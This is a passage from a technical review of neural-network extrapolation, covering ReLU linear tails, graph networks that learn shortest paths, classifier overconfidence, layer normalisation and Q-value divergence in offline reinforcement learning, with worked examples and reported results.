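| Electricity, window 3.14 | 12.2 | 12.0 |

The improvement on the electricity data shrank from 23 per cent to 1 per cent as the window grew, as expected with sigmoid units. On the tanh target, which itself levels off, the standard network already did well and the change made it worse. The change relies on a vague assumption that the target keeps varying for a while beyond the data.

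Another approach is a *physics-informed neural network*, whose training loss includes a penalty for violating a known differential equation. The geotechnical assessment tested this on a damped oscillation, with ten measurements from the first 0.36 seconds and the equation enforced at 30 points in the first second. A tanh network without the penalty fitted the measurements but was inaccurate between them. With the penalty, it matched the exact solution for the entire first second, then drifted away, and by two seconds it had lost the oscillation. The equation was still correct after the first second, but the penalty no longer applied there. A conventional solver avoids this problem because it applies the equation at every time step.

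### Testing an assumption near the edge

Data near the edge of the training range can help to choose between candidate assumptions. The usual method, cross-validation, hides some examples from throughout the range and picks the candidate that predicts them best. Aguilar and colleagues instead hid a strip at the edge, so that each candidate had to extrapolate a short distance. In 300 trials on a sine, the candidates were sine and cosine inputs, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and the plain input. Testing on the strip selected sine and cosine every time, while cross-validation selected them in 81 per cent of trials and a polynomial in the rest.

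The strip has to be wide enough for the candidates to separate. If they agree to within ε inside the range of the data and move apart at a rate r beyond it, the strip must be about √3 ε/r wide, which is 0.17 for ε = 0.01 and r = 0.1. The method is also limited to the assumptions on the list.

Aguilar and colleagues tested several nearly correct assumptions on targets that are periodic in several inputs. When the sine and cosine inputs had a frequency 10 per cent too low, the typical error outside the data was 0.258, compared with 0.008 for the right frequency and 0.554 for no periodic inputs. Inside the data, the wrong frequency had a lower error than the right one, 0.004 against 0.008. When four inputs jointly affected the target, using the correct sines and cosines for only some of them gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60, worse than the 0.35 without any. Even with the correct sines and cosines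 for every input, the network needs about 4ᵈ examples for d inputs, or roughly 65,000 for eight.

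## When does a ReLU network get distant inputs right?

A straight tail is exactly right when the target is also straight beyond the data. The function |x| bends only at zero, and Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero continues both lines with almost no error. They name two conditions for this success. The first, *representability*, is that some choice of weights makes the network compute the target exactly, so the target of a ReLU network must consist of finitely many linear pieces. The second, *observability*, is that the data determine which of the functions the network can compute is the right one. With one input, this requires all of the target's kinks to lie inside the training range, with some examples beyond the outermost kink on each side.

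A sawtooth can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose it has 50 teeth between x = 0 and x = 100, each rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0 over a length of 2. A network with 101 units can compute it exactly. If the network is trained only on the first three teeth, which end at x = 6 with slope −1, and it continues that last piece, it gives −94 at x = 100, where the sawtooth is 0. Extra units would not help, because the training examples include none of the other 47 teeth.

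A ReLU network can get distant inputs wrong even when it can represent the target and the training data cover every kink, so Rocha and colleagues' claim that success returns as soon as the target is representable is too strong. In the 2020 experiments of *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, networks extended |x| correctly under some training settings but not others, and Lopedoto and Weyde's ordinary networks got its tails badly wrong the same year. Examples on both sides of the corner don't rule out an extra kink further out, so training also has to avoid adding one. In one respect, |x| is a safer target than a straight line. The minimum-norm fit to |x| at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 is |x| itself, whereas without a free linear unit, a minimum-norm fit to y = x at the same points can bend.

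### Linear targets with several inputs

Lemma 1 of *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* applies to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained in the kernel regime on a linear target y = β · x with d input features. If the training examples include d vectors at right angles to each other and the negatives of those vectors, the trained network equals β · x everywhere, so 2d well-chosen examples are enough.

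A short calculation shows why the negatives matter. For a network without biases, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = [2(π − θ) x · x′ + |x||x′| sin θ] / 2π,

where θ is the angle between x and x′. Replacing x′ with −x′ turns θ into π − θ and flips the sign of x · x′. Subtracting the two kernels leaves

K(x, x′) − K(x, −x′) = x · x′.

A linear target has opposite values at opposite points, so each example and its negative together contribute an exactly linear function. The contributions of d such pairs can add up to a linear function with any coefficient vector β.

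The proof of Lemma 1 leaves out biases, and the cancellation fails with them. A bias acts like an extra input that always equals 1, so the points x = 1 and x = −1 become (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are not opposite. When trained on y = x at those two points, the average kernel-regime network with biases predicts 6.4 at x = 10, and its tail slope is 0.59 instead of 1.

Theorem 2 replaces the hand-picked examples with a condition on the training distribution. The region the distribution covers must contain a connected set with a point in every direction from the origin, as a cube around the origin does. Under this condition, the trained network converges to β · x at every input as the number of examples grows. For a network without biases, this is because f(tx) = t · f(x), so if it is right at one point in a direction, it is right along the whole ray.

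If a network has biases, its tail slope stays below 1 even with unlimited data. When noise-free examples of y = x fill the interval [−2, 2], the average kernel-regime network reproduces the line there, but its tail slope is 0.78. When they fill [−10, 10], the tail slope is 0.96. The guarantee is therefore a good approximation for ordinary networks only if the inputs are large compared with the biases.

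### Why full rank is not enough

A linear model with d inputs has d coefficients, so d linearly independent examples determine it completely. Statisticians call such data *full rank*. A ReLU network can use different coefficients in different parts of the input space, so examples from one part do not necessarily determine its coefficients elsewhere.

If the target is x₁ + x₂ and both inputs are positive in every training example, the L1 norm |x₁| + |x₂| also fits all the examples. A ReLU network can compute either function, but at (−5, −5) the target is −10 and the L1 norm is 10. Training need not produce either one. In the simplest case, with one input, no biases and a single example of y = x at x = 1, the average kernel-regime network predicts x for positive inputs and 0 for negative inputs, because the kernel between opposite directions is zero.

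*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) tested how the geometry of the training data affects extrapolation on linear targets. Some training sets covered all directions. Others held one input constant or restricted 1, 16 or 32 of the inputs to negative values. Errors outside the training region were small when the data covered all directions and much larger in the other cases. In plots with two inputs, the network's surface follows the target plane far from the origin when the examples surround the origin, but departs from it when they cover only one side.

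Some of the restricted cases are more informative about ReLUs than others. If an input never varies, even a linear model with a constant term cannot find that input's coefficient, because the constant can absorb its effect. If the inputs vary but are always negative, ordinary linear regression would recover a noise-free linear target exactly, so the network's failure is due to its flexibility only in this case.

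The researchers suggest that the theorem also helps explain why accidental correlations hurt neural networks. If a collection of photographs shows camels only in deserts, it lacks some combinations of features, much like the missing directions here. This is an analogy, since recognising a camel is not a linear task.

### Letting the architecture do the bending

Some networks do well on problems that are far from linear, such as finding shortest routes. These are usually *graph neural networks*. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by edges, which may carry weights such as distances. The network stores numbers at each node and updates them in rounds. In each round, it applies the same small MLP to each of a node's neighbours and combines the results, usually by adding them. Because it reuses that MLP at every node, it can run on graphs of any size.

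The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest distances in a similar way. In round k, the distance estimate for node u becomes

d[k][u] = min over neighbours v of (d[k−1][v] + w(v, u)),

where w(v, u) is the length of the edge. Suppose A is the starting point, with A–B of length 2, A–C of length 5 and B–C of length 1. After the first round, B has distance 2 and C has distance 5. In the second, C compares 5 with 2 + 1 and changes to 3.

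If the network combines neighbours by taking the minimum, its MLP only has to learn to add two numbers, which is a linear function. If it combines them by adding, the MLP has to reproduce the effect of a minimum over larger and larger numbers, and its linear behaviour far from the training data is usually wrong for that. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* calls the first arrangement *linear algorithmic alignment* and hypothesizes that a network can extrapolate if the architecture or the inputs supply the nonlinear operations, so that each MLP only has to learn a linear step.

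The researchers tested the hypothesis on three tasks. One was to find a graph's maximum degree, the largest number of edges at any node. Another was the shortest path. The last was the n-body problem: predicting the velocities of objects that attract each other by gravity, one time step ahead. The change there was to the inputs. Gravity pulls object u towards object v in proportion to

m_v (x_v − x_u) / |x_u − x_v|³,

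where m_v is the mass of v and the x's are positions. The original network received masses, positions and velocities, and the improved one also received this quantity for each pair of objects.

| Task | Design | Error on familiar kinds of input | Error on distant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum degree | sum | 6.5% | 70.6% |
| Maximum degree | maximum | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shortest path | sum | 6.1% | 43.8% |
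| Shortest path | minimum | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| n-body, new distances | original inputs | 1.2% | 11.0% |
| n-body, new distances | improved inputs | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| n-body, new masses | original inputs | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| n-body, new masses | improved inputs | 0.7% | 1.1% |

The distant inputs for the graph tasks included sizes, structures, edge weights and node features that the training graphs did not contain. The n-body result is less surprising than it looks, because the improved inputs already contain the law of gravity. The network only had to add them up, multiply by a constant and add the current velocity.

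The choice of training graphs mattered too. For the maximum degree, Theorem 3 gives a sufficient condition for correct extrapolation in the kernel regime when all nodes have identical features. Each training graph is described by four numbers: its maximum degree, its minimum degree, and each of these times the number of nodes that have it. The resulting vectors must span four dimensions. A path of n nodes gives (2, 1, 2n − 4, 2), so paths of every length together span only two. Training on paths gave an error of 94.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 for graphs in which every node has four edges, 11.0 for ladders, 6.4 for cycles, and 0.0 for trees and randomly generated general graphs. Complete graphs, in which every node is joined to every other, can't meet the condition either, because their maximum and minimum degrees are equal. Their error was still only 0.1 per cent, so the condition isn't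 necessary.

For shortest paths, the best training graphs were neither very sparse nor very dense. Training on general graphs gave an error of 0.0 per cent, compared with 8.9 for complete graphs, 19.3 for trees and 33.6 for paths. A tree has only one route between any two nodes, so training on trees gave the network no examples of one route being shorter than another. The researchers themselves guess that training on very sparse or very dense graphs leads to degenerate solutions.

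### From alignment to a guarantee

These experiments left open whether a trained network had really learned Bellman–Ford or only something close to it on the test graphs. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, settle this for networks that combine neighbours by taking the minimum. They start with a network of five parameters that performs one round:

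h(v) = max(0, w₂ · min over neighbours u of max(0, p·d(u) + q·w(u, v) + b₁) + b₂).

The network matches Bellman–Ford if w₂p = w₂q = 1, w₂b₁ + b₂ = 0, w₂ > 0 and b₁ ≥ 0. The last two conditions ensure that neither ReLU changes its input. Many parameter settings meet all these conditions, and all of them give the correct distances. The training set has eight graphs, each a path with one or two edges. If the network's error is below ε/20 at every node of these graphs, then on any graph its output is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the correct distance, plus or minus a further ε.

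Eight tiny graphs can be enough because the network's two ReLUs allow only four on/off combinations on such graphs, and each combination gives one linear function. The examples cover enough of these combinations to force the weights close to the right ones. In Rocha and colleagues' terms, the training set makes the target observable.

A larger network has many spare weights that could cause errors on graphs outside the training set, so the main theorem assumes a loss that penalizes each nonzero weight. A network with L rounds and m-layer MLPs needs mL + mK + K nonzero weights to implement K rounds of Bellman–Ford, or ten if all three numbers are 2. Nerem and colleagues prove that no network with fewer can fit their training graphs. A network near the lowest possible loss must therefore use exactly that many, and the training graphs then determine their values. If its loss is within a small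 ε of the minimum, its outputs on any graph are within a factor of 1 ± Mε of the correct ones, where M is the number of training nodes reachable from their starting points.

The theorem applies to networks that reach a low loss, however they were trained. Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the number of nonzero weights, so in their experiments Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. They report that the trained networks extrapolated.

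The network learns K rounds, so on a graph of any size it finds only the best route of at most K edges. Repeating the learned round could find longer routes, but small errors would compound. If each round overestimated distances by 0.1 per cent, two hundred rounds would overestimate them by 22 per cent.

*MINAR* (2026), which presents a method for finding the weights a graph network uses to carry out an algorithm, repeated this kind of training with two rounds. The training graphs had at most 6 nodes, and the test set consisted of hundreds of random graphs with up to 200 nodes. The method recovered the minimal set of weights that performs Bellman–Ford. Unexpectedly, those weights began to generalise later in training than the full network did, so the network seems to have handled larger graphs before those weights had fully learned the algorithm. Theoretical understanding of networks that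 learn algorithms is still limited, according to *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026).

### Is exactness required?

Rocha and colleagues argue more generally that a model is right on inputs outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. A close fit to the data is not enough, however small the error. They call this requirement *exactness at inference* and present it as a criterion, not a theorem.

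A quantity computed by a model is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to compute it, and of no other component. In one test, the target was 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin in the plane. Some networks computed r exactly by formula and fitted only the dependence on r. Their error was 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at angles missing from the training data. At new distances it was 4.88, worse than the 2.42 of ordinary networks. The formula for r handled changes in angle exactly but didn't help with changes in distance.

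The claim also explains why small errors can become large when a model repeats a step. If each of n steps adds an error of at most ε and magnifies the errors it receives by a factor L, the total error is at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.0001 and twenty steps, the bound is 0.002 for L = 1, about 0.66 for L = 1.5 and about 105 for L = 2. An exact round of Bellman–Ford has L = 1, because changing each distance by at most δ changes the minimum by at most δ. Small errors in the network therefore matter less when computing shortest paths than in most problems.

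Another experiment used the target sin(x² + y²), with 1,200 training points between distances 1 and 2.2 from the origin and test points out to distance 4. Networks with sine units fitted the training data between one and two orders of magnitude better than ReLU networks. Their error on the distant points was 1.10 to 1.31, against 2.33 for ReLU, and predicting zero everywhere would have been better than either. A search through formulas built from a fixed list of operations found sin(x² + y²). Unlike either network, this formula can be used to infer that 56 per cent of the distant points have the same value as points within the training range, because it repeats every 2π in x² + y². Whether the training data determine the values at distant points therefore depends on which functions are considered.

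Part of the criterion is nearly true by definition, since a model that is exactly right on every input must compute the target. The substantive claim is that approximate models fail outside the data, and this holds much more at large distances than at small ones. If the target's second derivative is at most c in size, the tangent at the edge of the data stays within δ of the target for a distance of √(2δ/c). With c = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, that is ten units, which may be enough for an application. Rocha and colleagues' own GELU network tracked x² tolerably well between 3 and 6, although no GELU network computes a parabola. They also accept that a network that levels off can stay close to a target that levels off without having learned anything about the region.

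The graph results do not refute the criterion. By Rocha and colleagues' standard, a refutation would need a fitted network that exactly matches a target that is not piecewise linear, on inputs chosen to make the network fail. Bellman–Ford is piecewise linear because it takes a minimum of sums. For a fixed number of neighbours, a plain ReLU network could even compute that minimum itself.

They also argue that when today's networks are exact, it is nearly always because people wrote a symmetry, a conservation law or a memory structure into the architecture. The n-body inputs fit this description almost perfectly. The shortest-path networks fit it only partly. Nerem and colleagues chose the minimum themselves, so their result doesn't show whether training could have picked it over a sum, but training did find the weights that perform the addition, and the penalty on nonzero weights removed the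 rest. Formula search also depends on what people supply. When Rocha and colleagues took the sine off its list of operations, the best remaining formulas were within 4 per cent of each other and all wrong, with a residual of 0.022 where the correct formula had practically none.

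## Do large networks for images and text extrapolate linearly too?

An image classifier takes thousands of numbers and returns one score per class. If it consists of ReLU units, each score becomes linear far enough out along any ray, as in any other ReLU network. The main consequence is that the classifier is overconfident on distant inputs.

### Confidence along a ray

The *softmax* function turns scores f₁, …, f_K into probabilities. Class k gets exp(f_k) divided by the sum of exp(f_r) over all classes, and the classifier's *confidence* is the largest of these probabilities. Multiply an input by a growing factor α. Beyond some point every score has the form s_r α + c_r, and the probability of class k is

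1 / (1 + Σ exp((s_r − s_k)α + c_r − c_k)),

where the sum runs over the other classes. If class k has the largest slope, every exponent goes to minus infinity and the confidence goes to 1. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens along almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical coefficients in any linear region, which they consider a very weak condition.

For example, suppose classes A, B and C have slopes 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, and B's score also has a constant of 1.

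| α | Scores of A, B, C | Most likely class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 1.3, −0.2 | B | 60% |
| 5 | 2.5, 2.5, −1 | A and B tie | 49% |
| 10 | 5, 4, −2 | A | 73% |
| 50 | 25, 16, −10 | A | 99.99% |

Confidence can fall at first, but the class whose score has the steepest slope always ends up with the highest score. A common correction for overconfident classifiers divides all scores by a constant, the *temperature*, before the softmax. With a temperature of 10, the confidence in the example still reaches 99.99 per cent at α = 455.

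Hein and colleagues tested this in 2018 on ReLU classifiers for four sets of small images: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and SVHN (photos of house numbers). They scaled up images of uniform random noise and looked for the smallest scaling factor that raised the classifier's confidence to 99.9 per cent. They also measured average confidence on ordinary test images and on unscaled, smoothed noise images.

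| Training data | Confidence on its own test images | Confidence on smoothed noise | Median factor for 99.9% on uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 46% | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 98% | 72% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 83% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 61% | 9.9 |

The scaled images are not valid, because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1 and the theorem requires scaling without limit. But when Hein and colleagues reduced all values above 1 to 1, the classifiers still had a confidence above 95 per cent on at least 98.7 per cent of the images. With a scaling factor of 8.1, this sets about 88 per cent of the values to 1.

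They then trained classifiers to give every class the same probability on noise, including the noise images that made the classifier most confident, of those they could find by changing each pixel by at most 0.3. On CIFAR-10, confidence on smoothed noise fell to 10 per cent, the lowest possible with ten classes, and the test error didn't rise. Scaling up an input could still make the classifier highly confident, although the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3. On CIFAR-100 the median factor stayed at 9.9.

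Networks whose units compute exp(−γ|x − x_l|²) avoid the problem. Each unit responds only near one training example x_l, so every score approaches zero far from all of them. Hein and colleagues derive a distance beyond which the probabilities are nearly equal. With ten classes, γ = 1 and output weights that differ by at most 100 in total between any two classes, every probability is within one percentage point of 10 per cent once the input is about 2.6 or more from the nearest training example.

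### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Larger networks on realistic inputs often don't extrapolate linearly. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions move towards the *optimal constant solution*, the single prediction that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training set, and for squared error it is the average target.

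The experiments used eight datasets, including CIFAR-10, 200 classes of ImageNet, skin images, faces and Amazon reviews. The image models were ResNet and VGG convolutional networks, and the text model was DistilBERT, a small transformer. The shifted test data included blurred or noisy images, sketches of objects that appeared only as photos in the training data, and reviews by new users. The three training losses were cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers), squared error, and a loss for networks that predict both a mean and a standard deviation.

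A second, simple classifier, trained to tell test inputs from training inputs, measured how unusual each test set was. The score is the average probability that this classifier gives to the correct answer on the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. As the score rose, predictions generally moved closer to the optimal constant solution for all three losses. However, the score can be high even when the task is no harder. For example, if the test set contains only the training images with some particular feature, the second classifier can recognise the feature, but the network was trained on many such images.

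The result for text is weaker than it looks. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the misclassified reviews from the new users. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would bring the average prediction closer to the constant.

Smaller outputs can't explain all the results. They would also even out a classifier's probabilities, but with the third loss the predicted spread grew as the inputs became more unusual. A network that ignores its input should predict a large spread, since it has to allow for the variation among all the targets.

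Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to weighted sums that shrink inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds biases. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of ordinary inputs lie mostly along them. For example, a unit with weights (3, 0) gives a weighted sum of 6 for the feature vector (2, 0), but zero for the equally long vector (0, 2), which leaves only the bias. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the more an image was rotated or the noisier it was, the less its features lay along the directions the next layer responds to. The weighted sums shrank in the later layers, and they shrank more the deeper the layer. A ResNet trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern on sketches and artistic renditions.

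If the weighted sums vanish at some layer, the rest of the network receives only biases and its output is a constant. Kang and colleagues computed this constant for networks trained with cross-entropy and squared error and found it close to the optimal constant. Training doesn't guarantee this. With squared error and a last layer w · φ + c, the gradient for c is zero when c equals the average target minus the average of w · φ over the training set. This is close to the optimal constant, the average target, only if the average of w · φ is near zero.

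They also prove a version for two-class classifiers without biases. As such a network gets deeper and wider, training pushes each layer's weights towards responding to a single direction, so features that miss that direction at any layer produce a very small output. The proof assumes that no input exceeds a fixed length.

The drift towards a constant prediction has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits to fool a classifier, the features grew and the predictions moved away from the constant, even though a second classifier could tell the altered digits from the originals. In a network that predicts a person's age from a photo, blurring the image moved predictions towards the average, but noise that sets random pixels to extreme values raised the predicted age. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They don't yet know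 which kinds of shift produce the drift.

The drift can make a system cautious if the loss is chosen suitably. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, naming any given class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network trained to predict rewards therefore drifts towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining. Such networks declined more often as the images became noisier or less familiar, while an ordinary classifier almost never declined, because declining is never the correct label in its training data.

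### Longer inputs and unfamiliar inputs

The findings of Kang and colleagues are compatible with linear tails because the two results concern different ways of moving away from the data. Multiplying an image by 8 moves it farther from the origin in the same direction, while rotating it, adding noise or redrawing it as a sketch mostly changes its direction.

A ReLU network without biases is exactly linear along each ray from the origin, so its scores can be small in unfamiliar directions but still grow in size without limit along any ray where they aren't exactly zero. Suppose two classes have scores 10 apart on a typical photo, which gives a confidence of 99.995 per cent. On a noise image of the same length, the gap might be 0.5 and the confidence 62 per cent. Multiplying the noise image by 20 raises the gap to 10, so the confidence is again 99.995 per cent.

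The 2018 experiments show both effects. All four classifiers were less confident on smoothed noise than on their own test images, as expected from the drift, but scaling up noise made them almost certain. The networks were also similar, since Hein and colleagues used ResNets for three of their datasets. ResNets usually contain *batch normalisation*, which, after training, subtracts fixed numbers from its inputs and divides the results by other fixed numbers. This step is affine, so the tails stay linear.

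Valid images can't be scaled up much. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so its length, measured from an all-black image, is at most about 55. A uniform noise image has a length of about 32, so it can become at most 1.7 times as long. Most unusual images that a classifier meets in practice are therefore unusual in direction, so the drift matters more for them than the linear tail.

A wide network in the kernel regime can show the same two effects. Ziomek and colleagues note that with a very large number of inputs, the kernel is nearly constant at moderate input lengths. The prediction is then a weighted sum of nearly equal kernel values, so it hardly depends on the input. At greater lengths, the kernel grows and the tail determines the prediction.

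### What layer normalisation changes

For each input separately, *layer normalisation* subtracts the mean of a layer's values from each value and divides by their standard deviation. The values 1, 2 and 6 become −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39, and so do 10, 20 and 60. Most versions then apply a learned scale and shift to each value.

If the first layer computes Wx + b and then normalises the result, scaling x by t changes the value before normalisation to tWx + b. As t grows, b matters less, and the normalised values approach those of Wx alone. The output therefore approaches a constant along each ray, usually a different one for each direction. The theorem on overconfidence doesn't apply, because the network is no longer piecewise linear and every class has a tail slope of zero. However, the prediction the network approaches along a ray can still be confident.

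Ziomek and colleagues show that, in the kernel regime, some finite training set makes the average prediction of an infinitely wide, fully connected network without layer normalisation grow without limit (Theorem 3.1). This holds for ReLUs and other activations for which scaling the input by a positive number scales the output by a fixed power of that number. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the average prediction below a fixed bound at every input, for every training set (Theorem 3.3). In an appendix, they extend this to smooth activations such as GELU, whose tails are linear.

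The one-row network used earlier for the neural tangent kernel shows how this works. Normalising the weighted sums before the ReLU changes the kernel K to

K(x, x′) / (√(1 + x²) √(1 + x′²)),

so the kernel of an input with itself is 1 however far out the input lies. The trained network is then the plain network's fit to the targets yⱼ√(1 + xⱼ²), divided by √(1 + x²). The fit grows linearly and so does the divisor, so their ratio levels off. For y = x² at −3, 0 and 3, the normalised network levels off at 9.6 on both sides. At x = 30 it gives 9.6, the plain network gives 91, and the correct value is 900.

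The general bound follows from writing the kernel as a product of features, K(x, x′) = ψ(x) · ψ(x′). If K(x, x) is at most C everywhere, no feature vector is longer than √C. Let G be the table of kernel values between training examples, y the list of targets, and λ_min the smallest eigenvalue of G. The trained network is ψ(x) · w, where w combines the training examples' features with coefficients G⁻¹y. The squared length of w is yᵀG⁻¹y, which is at most |y|²/λ_min. Therefore

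|f(x)| ≤ √(C/λ_min) · |y|.

For the three parabola examples, C is 1 and λ_min is 0.48, so the bound is 18.3, about twice the true limit of 9.6. The bound becomes much looser when examples lie close together. With two examples, at 0 and 0.1, λ_min is 0.021 and the bound is seven times the length of y.

The formula printed in Theorem 3.3 is different, the number of examples times √(C · max|y| / λ_min), and can't be right in general. Multiplying all targets by 100 multiplies the prediction by 100 but the printed formula by only 10. For targets of 900, 0 and 900, the network levels off at 962, which is above the printed formula's 130 but below the corrected formula's 1,834. The error doesn't affect the conclusion that a finite bound exists.

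A perfect fit to the data isn't enough to guarantee a bound of this kind (Proposition 3.4). For a finite network with fixed weights, some bound is easy to find. A normalised list of n values has length √n (without the learned scale and shift), so later layers receive only inputs from a sphere, and a continuous function on a sphere has a maximum. But that maximum depends on the weights, and Ziomek and colleagues show that weights with the lowest possible training loss can give arbitrarily large outputs at distant inputs. A bound that depends only on the data therefore needs assumptions about the starting weights and how training changes them.

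In their tests of finite networks on a sine wave, a line and a parabola, the predictions of networks with layer normalisation levelled off soon after leaving the range of the training data, whether the normalisation came before the first hidden layer, the last or both. This made extrapolation worse for the line.

A second test used data on 45,730 proteins, and the network predicted a measure of structural difference from nine measurements per protein. It was trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on a set that included larger ones. The table gives the R² of the predictions.

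| Model | R² on proteins of familiar size | R² on larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No layer normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The network without normalisation made more extreme predictions for large proteins. But bounded predictions can't be the whole reason for the improvement, because XGBoost did worst and its predictions are also bounded, since a decision tree predicts a constant beyond its outermost split.

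In the third test, networks learned to predict age from photos of faces from four ethnic groups and were then tested on people outside those groups. With layer normalisation before the first hidden layer, R² was 0.68 on the familiar groups and 0.47 on the others. With normalisation before both layers, it was 0.66 and 0.42. The network without normalisation did equally well on the familiar groups and worst on the others. Photos of people from another ethnic group aren't far from the training data in the way that points a long way along a ray are, so this gain probably has little to do with the limit at infinity. Ziomek and colleagues caution that a bounded prediction need not be correct.

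### Runaway value estimates

Linear tails are especially harmful in *offline reinforcement learning*, where a program learns to choose actions, such as a robot's, from a fixed set of recorded attempts. A network Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Its training target is the reward r plus γ times its own highest estimate for any action in the next state, where γ is slightly below 1. The network therefore learns from its own estimates, including those for actions that are not in the recordings.

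Suppose a network has a single weight, Q = wa, for actions between −1 and 1. Every recorded action is 0.5 and earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The correct value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, which requires w = 20. When w is positive, the highest-valued action is 1, so the target is 1 + 0.9w while the prediction is 0.5w. At w = 20, the prediction is 10 but the target is 19. Training raises w to close the gap, but the target rises faster than the prediction, so w grows forever.

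Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call this *self-excitation* and analyse it with the neural tangent kernel K. Let x be a recorded state and action, and x* the next state with its highest-valued action. A training step that raises the prediction at x in proportion to K(x, x) also raises the target in proportion to γK(x*, x). With one example, the values diverge if γK(x*, x) is larger than K(x, x). With many examples, they diverge if the matrix γK(X*, X) − K(X, X) has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. The analysis assumes that the highest-valued actions and the kernel's overall pattern have stabilised, which Yue and colleagues observed in their experiments but could not explain.

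Linear tails make this condition easy to meet, because the kernel of a plain ReLU network grows as inputs get farther away. In one example from Yue and colleagues, changing a two-layer network's prediction at (0.1, 0.2) changed its prediction at (4, 4) by about 4.5 times as much. The highest-valued actions also tend to be extreme, since a linear trend peaks at the edge of the allowed range.

The theory predicts quite precisely how the failure unfolds. For a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent, the inverse of the error should fall linearly to zero at a specific step. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500, predicted a collapse at step 605, and saw the network fail there. With the Adam optimiser, values should grow as time raised to the power of the number of layers, and in a three-layer network they did grow roughly as the cube of time.

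With a single example, layer normalisation after the first layer removes self-excitation entirely. The kernel of every input with itself is then the same constant C, and no kernel value can exceed C. Since γ is below 1, γ times any kernel value is less than C. For recorded action 0.5 and extreme action 1 in the one-row network, the comparison is 1.28 against 1.25 without normalisation and 0.81 against 1 with it. With many examples, Yue and colleagues argue that normalisation keeps the eigenvalues small. In their experiments it did, while weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

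In a 2023 study, adding layer normalisation to an existing method raised its average score on six maze tasks from 29.6 to 80.8. The best of the other methods scored 77.2. On simulated walking tasks with only 1 per cent of the recorded data, normalisation raised one method's total score over nine tasks from 50 to 300 and another's from 70 to 228. It made little difference with all the data.

Later work found that layer normalisation doesn't solve the whole problem. In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), the recorded actions on four tasks had an average size of 62 to 84 per cent of the maximum. The actions with the highest learned value averaged 95 to 99 per cent without layer normalisation and 94 to 99 per cent with it. A bounded function can still rise up to the edge of the allowed range of actions, which is close to the data.

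The 2025 method combines layer normalisation with two further changes. One multiplies all rewards by a large constant, which makes the network distinguish more finely between recorded and unrecorded actions. The other penalises high values for impossible actions, typically 100 to 1,000 times beyond the allowed range, which pulls the trend down. In a demonstration, the true values formed a cone that rises in all directions from the centre, and the network saw only the part within a radius of 0.5. Scaling the targets by 100 lowered the predictions outside that radius relative to those inside, even though the true values keep rising there. This error is intentional, because the goal is to stop the program from preferring actions it has no evidence about.

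*WOMBET* (2026), a method for transferring experience between tasks, still uses layer normalisation to limit the size of Q. The limit is the length of the last layer's weights times the length of the normalised features, which is 16 times the length of the weights for 256 units without a learned scale. Training can enlarge the weights, so the method also takes the lowest estimate from several networks.

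### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, differ from plain ReLU networks in three ways that matter for extrapolation. They use *attention*, which updates each word's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from other words, with weights given by a softmax over products of vectors. Many also use gated units, and nearly all use layer normalisation or a close variant.

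Without biases or normalisation, attention by itself grows linearly once its inputs are large. Multiplying every input vector by t multiplies the products of queries and keys by t², so the softmax soon puts almost all its weight on the highest product. For example, scores of 1 and 0.5 give weights of 62 and 38 per cent, but at t = 10 the scores are 100 and 50 and the first weight is practically 1. The output is then t times a fixed vector. Gated units can grow faster than linearly. Many recent language models multiply one weighted sum by Swish, a smooth relative of the ReLU, applied to another weighted sum. Where both sums are positive, the product grows as t².

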